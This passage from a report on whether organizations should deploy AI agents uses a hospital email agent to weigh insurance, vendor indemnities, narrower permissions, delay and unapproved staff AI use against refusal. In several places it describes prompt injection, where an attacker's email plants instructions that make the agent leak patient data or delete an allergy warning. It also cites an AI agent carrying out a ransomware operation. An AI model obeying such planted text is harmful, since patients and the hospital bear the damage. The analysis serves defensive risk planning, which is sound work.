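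Criteria also need someone with the authority to apply them. In Aikido Security's survey, respondents most often said that executive leadership decides on risky releases (35%) and that security leadership is held accountable (29%). Where the security team was accountable for a problem with AI, it had made the decision itself in only 34% of cases. In the other cases, a security chief could conclude that an agent was too expensive to protect and still be unable to stop its release.

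Some employees have never seen the criteria. SANS, which trains security professionals, found that 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal program for managing AI risk when asked identically worded questions. Some of the gap may be because the two groups work for different organizations, but SANS thinks it reflects a real difference in perception. A program that security staff don't know about is unlikely to stop many deployments.

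The number of agents may soon make individual approval impractical. Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, according to ITPro. Reviewing each agent for one hour would take nearly 80 people a full year. Companies of that scale would have to approve most agents by category, and only some of the agents in a category of thousands will be worth the cost of securing.

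## Can insurance, a narrower scope or a delay take the place of refusal?

Each can replace refusal, but they solve different problems. Insurance helps an organization that can afford a deployment's average losses but not a rare, very large one. A narrower scope helps when one permission accounts for most of the cost of security, and a delay helps when that cost is likely to fall soon. An organization also has to weigh these options against what it would lose by refusing, which critics of refusal say is more than it seems.

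### How a premium puts a price on residual risk

A premium is the price an insurer charges to take over residual risk. It covers the claims the insurer expects to pay, its expenses, some profit and a margin for uncertainty.

The hospital board in the earlier example would accept at most a 1% chance per year of losing more than $10 million. The email agent would have saved $300,000 a year against an expected loss of $89,000, but it would have broken the limit by adding a 0.6% chance of a $12 million loss. Suppose an insurer offers to pay up to $10 million of any loss beyond the first $1 million. It would expect to pay $60,000 a year in claims. If it aims to pay out 60 cents of every dollar it collects, it would charge $100,000 a year.

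With insurance, the hospital would keep $29,000 of the expected loss and gain $171,000 a year, compared with $211,000 without it. The insurance would cost an average of $40,000 a year and lower the hospital's chance of losing more than $10 million from 1.2% to 0.6%, and the board could then approve the agent.

Insurance would not have helped if the agent had been too expensive on average. A premium that covers the insurer's costs is higher than the expected loss it replaces, so a deployment that already loses money would lose more. Insurance could have helped only if the insurer charged too little, and then its shareholders or other customers would have paid for the hospital's risk.

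An injured patient is more likely to receive compensation if the hospital is insured. An insurer can also make an injury less likely by charging less for safer systems. Fortune (2025) described a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), that bases its prices on how safe an agent is and commissions audits to test whether agents can be made to leak data or act dangerously. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) treats autonomy and delegated authority as a continuum for underwriting, which suggests that an agent with fewer permissions should cost less to insure.

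The record of cyber insurance is discouraging, however. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on making their customers secure.

### What insurers have started to exclude

Most business policies used to say nothing about AI, so insurers paid for AI-related losses by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how that is changing. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a unit of Verisk that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three:

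- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, from a general liability policy if the harm arises out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work, so it matters more to the hospital's vendor than to the hospital.

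According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' trade association Big I, the forms define generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition would cover the email agent.

The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. The exclusion also applies to policies that protect directors and professionals.

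It is unclear how many organizations have lost cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. But approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. Hinton (2026) notes in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the Verisk forms. More exclusions are likely, because Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting some for AI agents.

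### Can an organization buy cover for an AI-related breach now?

Insurance can take the place of refusal up to a point. In April 2026, Cowbell launched a cyber policy in the US that expressly covers AI-related incidents up to $10 million, for organizations with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reported a separate policy for smaller firms in November. Two specialists, Armilla and AIUC, offer up to $25 million and $50 million respectively. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not users of someone else's service, so it would probably exclude the hospital.

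An ordinary cyber policy may also pay for a breach involving AI. CSIS reproduces an analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that paired 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of policy and found 90 of the 112 combinations excluded. Privacy and security breaches involving AI were among the few still covered, under standalone cyber policies. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* says existing policies already cover most AI losses, with general liability the exception. Berkley's exclusion shows that this claim is too broad, but both sources indicate that breaches are covered.

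It is harder to tell whether the insurer would pay for this attack, in which the attacker only sends an email and the agent then misuses permissions that the hospital gave it. Coverage under a cyber policy may depend on whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). Beazley's September clarification deals with attackers who use AI but leaves open questions about the customer's own AI (Rosanes, 2026, *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*). That month, AXA XL published four examples of AI losses, including a data breach, without saying which policy would pay for each (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four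 Policies*).

The hospital should therefore describe the attack to its insurer and get a written answer before relying on the policy. In the example, the hospital would exceed its 1% limit only if the chance of the insurer rejecting the claim were above two-thirds. But a policy that might well not pay is poor value at $100,000 a year.

### Is a refusal to insure a reason to decline?

An insurer's blanket exclusion of AI risks is weak evidence that a particular deployment is dangerous. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that exclusion is a choice, since some insurers offer to cover many of the risks that others exclude. They relied on insurers' public statements, which probably overstate what the policies would pay for. According to EconoFact, a site that explains economic policy, insurers are reluctant to cover AI because they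 lack reliable data on losses and fear that the losses could be extremely large.

An insurer can also have good reason to refuse a risk that each of its customers could sensibly take. Suppose it covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 0.6% chance per year of a $10 million claim. If the hospitals' risks are independent, the insurer can expect about six claims a year, or $60 million, and will very rarely face more than 15. If all the hospitals run the same model and one flaw exposes them together, each hospital's risk and the insurer's average annual cost stay the same, but the insurer has a 0.6% chance each year of owing $10 billion at once.

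It would be more telling if an insurer examined this hospital's agent and turned it down while covering similar agents elsewhere. The hospital should then ask what the insurer found. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers have mostly not priced the agent risks they already carry, so an offer of cover is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

An insurer's refusal can change the decision even when it reveals little about the risk, because a hospital without cover would have to bear the $12 million loss itself. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. That is true of a company whose customers demand proof of insurance, but a hospital group with large reserves could run the agent uninsured. A refusal to insure is therefore better evidence of whether an organization can afford the risk than of how large the risk is.

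### What vendors promise to pay

The hospital could instead ask its vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, but these promises are usually narrow. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, which would not include a claim over a deleted allergy warning. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, counts six exclusions from that promise, including cases where the customer disabled safety features.

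OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability for most other losses at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS. Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, have a similar cap and, with some exceptions, rule out compensation for lost profits or data. In September 2026, OpenAI made users of its autonomous agents liable for transactions those agents make on their behalf, according to ConductAtlas.

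If the hospital paid its vendor $50,000 a year under such a cap, it could recover at most $50,000 of a $12 million loss, or about 0.4%. The hospital may be able to negotiate better terms, since it has more email agents to choose from than a vendor has leading models. A generous indemnity would also give the vendor a reason to make the agent safer, which insurance bought by the hospital would not. But a start-up with $3 million in the bank cannot pay a $12 million claim, and a single flaw may affect fifty of its customers, so the hospital should check what insurance the vendor carries.

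### Removing one permission

Unlike insurance and indemnities, a narrower scope makes the harm itself less likely or less severe. Leung and colleagues recommend narrowing the scope before buying insurance when an agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it can read private data, receives text from outsiders and can send messages out. An attacker can use such an agent to steal data, but removing any one of the three abilities blocks this kind of theft. If the hospital's agent could not send information outside by email or any other means, a planted instruction could not make it leak a list of patients.

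That would not stop an attacker from deleting an allergy warning, so the hospital also has to consider what the agent may change. In this invented example, the expected loss includes harm to patients:

| What the agent may do | Benefit per year | Security per year | Expected loss per year | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update all records, including allergies | $300,000 | $250,000 | $110,000 | −$60,000 |
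| Update all records except allergies | $260,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| Draft changes for clerks to enter | $120,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Sort the mail | $40,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | −$10,000 |

Letting the agent edit allergy records is worth $40,000 a year to the hospital but adds $240,000 to the cost, mostly because pharmacists have to approve the changes. Without that permission, the agent is worth running. Clerks continue to enter allergies by hand, and patients bear the smaller risk that the agent sends their letters to the wrong address.

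Further narrowing makes the hospital worse off. An agent that only sorts mail is very safe, but the hospital still has to pay for isolation and logging, which cost more than the sorting is worth. The hospital should remove a permission when it costs more to secure than it adds in value, and decline the deployment if no combination of permissions would be worth more than the total cost of securing it. Some products depend on the dangerous permission for their value. A purchasing agent that cannot place orders, for example, may save almost nothing.

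The savings in the table are real only if the records system itself blocks the agent from the allergy field, because an attacker's email could override an instruction to the model. The hospital should also check for indirect routes, such as a free-text note that doctors read alongside the allergy list. Someone also has to resist requests to restore the permission after the agent has run for six months without trouble, because those months provide no evidence of how it would handle allergies.

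### When waiting beats both deploying and refusing

Suppose a deployment would bring in $4 million a year. Security and the remaining expected loss would total $5 million this year. That total will fall to $3.5 million a year from next year, whether or not the organization deploys this year.

| Decision | First year | Each of the next four years | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −$1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
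| Wait a year, then deploy | $0 | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Refuse for good | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Deploying now is better than never deploying, but waiting a year is better still because it avoids the first year's loss. An organization that looked only at this year's figures would refuse and might not reconsider, whereas looking only at the five-year total would lead it to deploy a year too early.

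If the forecast fall in cost does not happen, the organization that waited can still refuse, and it will have lost only what it spent keeping the project open. If that were $200,000, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the chance of the fall were above 10%. An organization that had deployed would have lost $1 million and would also have to pay to withdraw the system.

### If attackers improve as fast as defenses

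The forecast above assumes that attackers do not adapt. Suppose this year's $5 million consists of $2 million for security and $3 million in expected losses. Next year, better safeguards at the same price halve the chance that an attack succeeds, which cuts the expected loss to $1.5 million. If attackers also launch twice as many attacks, the expected loss returns to $3 million and the total to $5 million. If this pattern repeated every year, waiting would amount to permanent refusal, and the organization would also have to pay for an annual review.

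Waiting pays off only if the total stays below $4 million, which means the number of attacks must grow by less than a third. If the number tripled, the total would reach $6.5 million, and organizations that had already deployed should consider withdrawing.

Attackers are improving quickly in some respects. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that the time between a software flaw being disclosed and being exploited fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. In July, the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware operation in which a human chose the target and an AI agent did the rest. If attacks no longer need a paid team, criminals can afford to attack small hospitals that were not worth their time before.

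These examples concern hacking in general. Defenders have also made progress against planted instructions. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the strongest models resisted standard attacks far better than an older one did. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more over the next year. A delay should therefore end only when the total cost, including expected losses, falls below a set limit. A better safeguard alone is not enough, because attackers may have improved in the meantime.

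### Will employees use unapproved tools instead?

If a hospital turns down the email agent, its clerks may paste patients' emails into a public chatbot instead. This is a serious objection to refusal, because the hospital would then have less control than if it had bought the agent. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, nearly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. IBM's 2025 study of organizations that had suffered breaches found that one in five had a breach involving AI tools used without approval. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organizations with a lot of such use than at those with little or none, although the organizations with more unapproved use may also have been careless in other ways.

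The hospital's insurance might not cover unapproved AI use either. In 2026, Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covered it and several exclusions that ruled it out.

The hospital should count this danger as a cost of refusing, but only the part that the agent would prevent. Suppose clerks' use of public chatbots causes an expected loss of $80,000 a year, and the agent would reduce it to $20,000 by taking over most of the work. The hospital should then add $60,000 a year to the agent's benefits, just enough for the full version in the table above to break even. But if an approved chatbot with no access to the records system would achieve the same reduction for $25,000 a year, the hospital would do better to decline the full agent and buy the chatbot.

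A public chatbot can expose what a clerk types into it, but it cannot delete an allergy warning. An unapproved agent that runs commands on a clerk's computer might be able to delete one, so the hospital needs to block such software whether or not it buys the email agent.

### Will rivals gain?

AI developers argue that if they pause alone, less careful rivals will take the lead. A company that uses AI can make the same argument about its competitors, sometimes correctly. In the waiting example, suppose that customers who leave during the year's delay never come back. If losing them cuts the annual benefit by more than 6.25%, from $4 million to below $3.75 million, deploying now becomes better over five years. In a market where customers rarely switch suppliers, a short delay could easily cost that much.

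A rival's advantage is a reason to deploy only if there is evidence that the advantage is real. A rival that skips $400,000 of safeguards will look more efficient until someone attacks it. If its deployment loses money once expected losses are counted, copying it would usually be a mistake. A larger rival may have lower security costs per customer, though a smaller company can sometimes match them by buying security from a vendor. Even a real advantage doesn't justify exceeding a limit that protects other people, since a hospital's patients are no safer because a competing hospital takes the same risk with its patients.

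### Is the old process any safer?

The clerks make mistakes too, and criminals also break into organizations without AI agents. According to a headline on Insurance-Canada.ca, two-thirds of ransomware deployments still start with compromised credentials, such as stolen passwords.

Only the part of these losses that the agent would eliminate counts in its favor. If the clerks' errors and security failures cost $40,000 a year and the agent would eliminate $30,000 of that, the hospital should add $30,000 to the agent's benefit. It can add the whole $40,000 only if the agent replaces the old process completely, which seldom happens. While clerks continue to enter allergies, an attacker can still steal their passwords, and can now steal the agent's account too. Better protection for staff accounts would reduce the ransomware risk with or without the agent, so the hospital can buy it and still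 decline the deployment.
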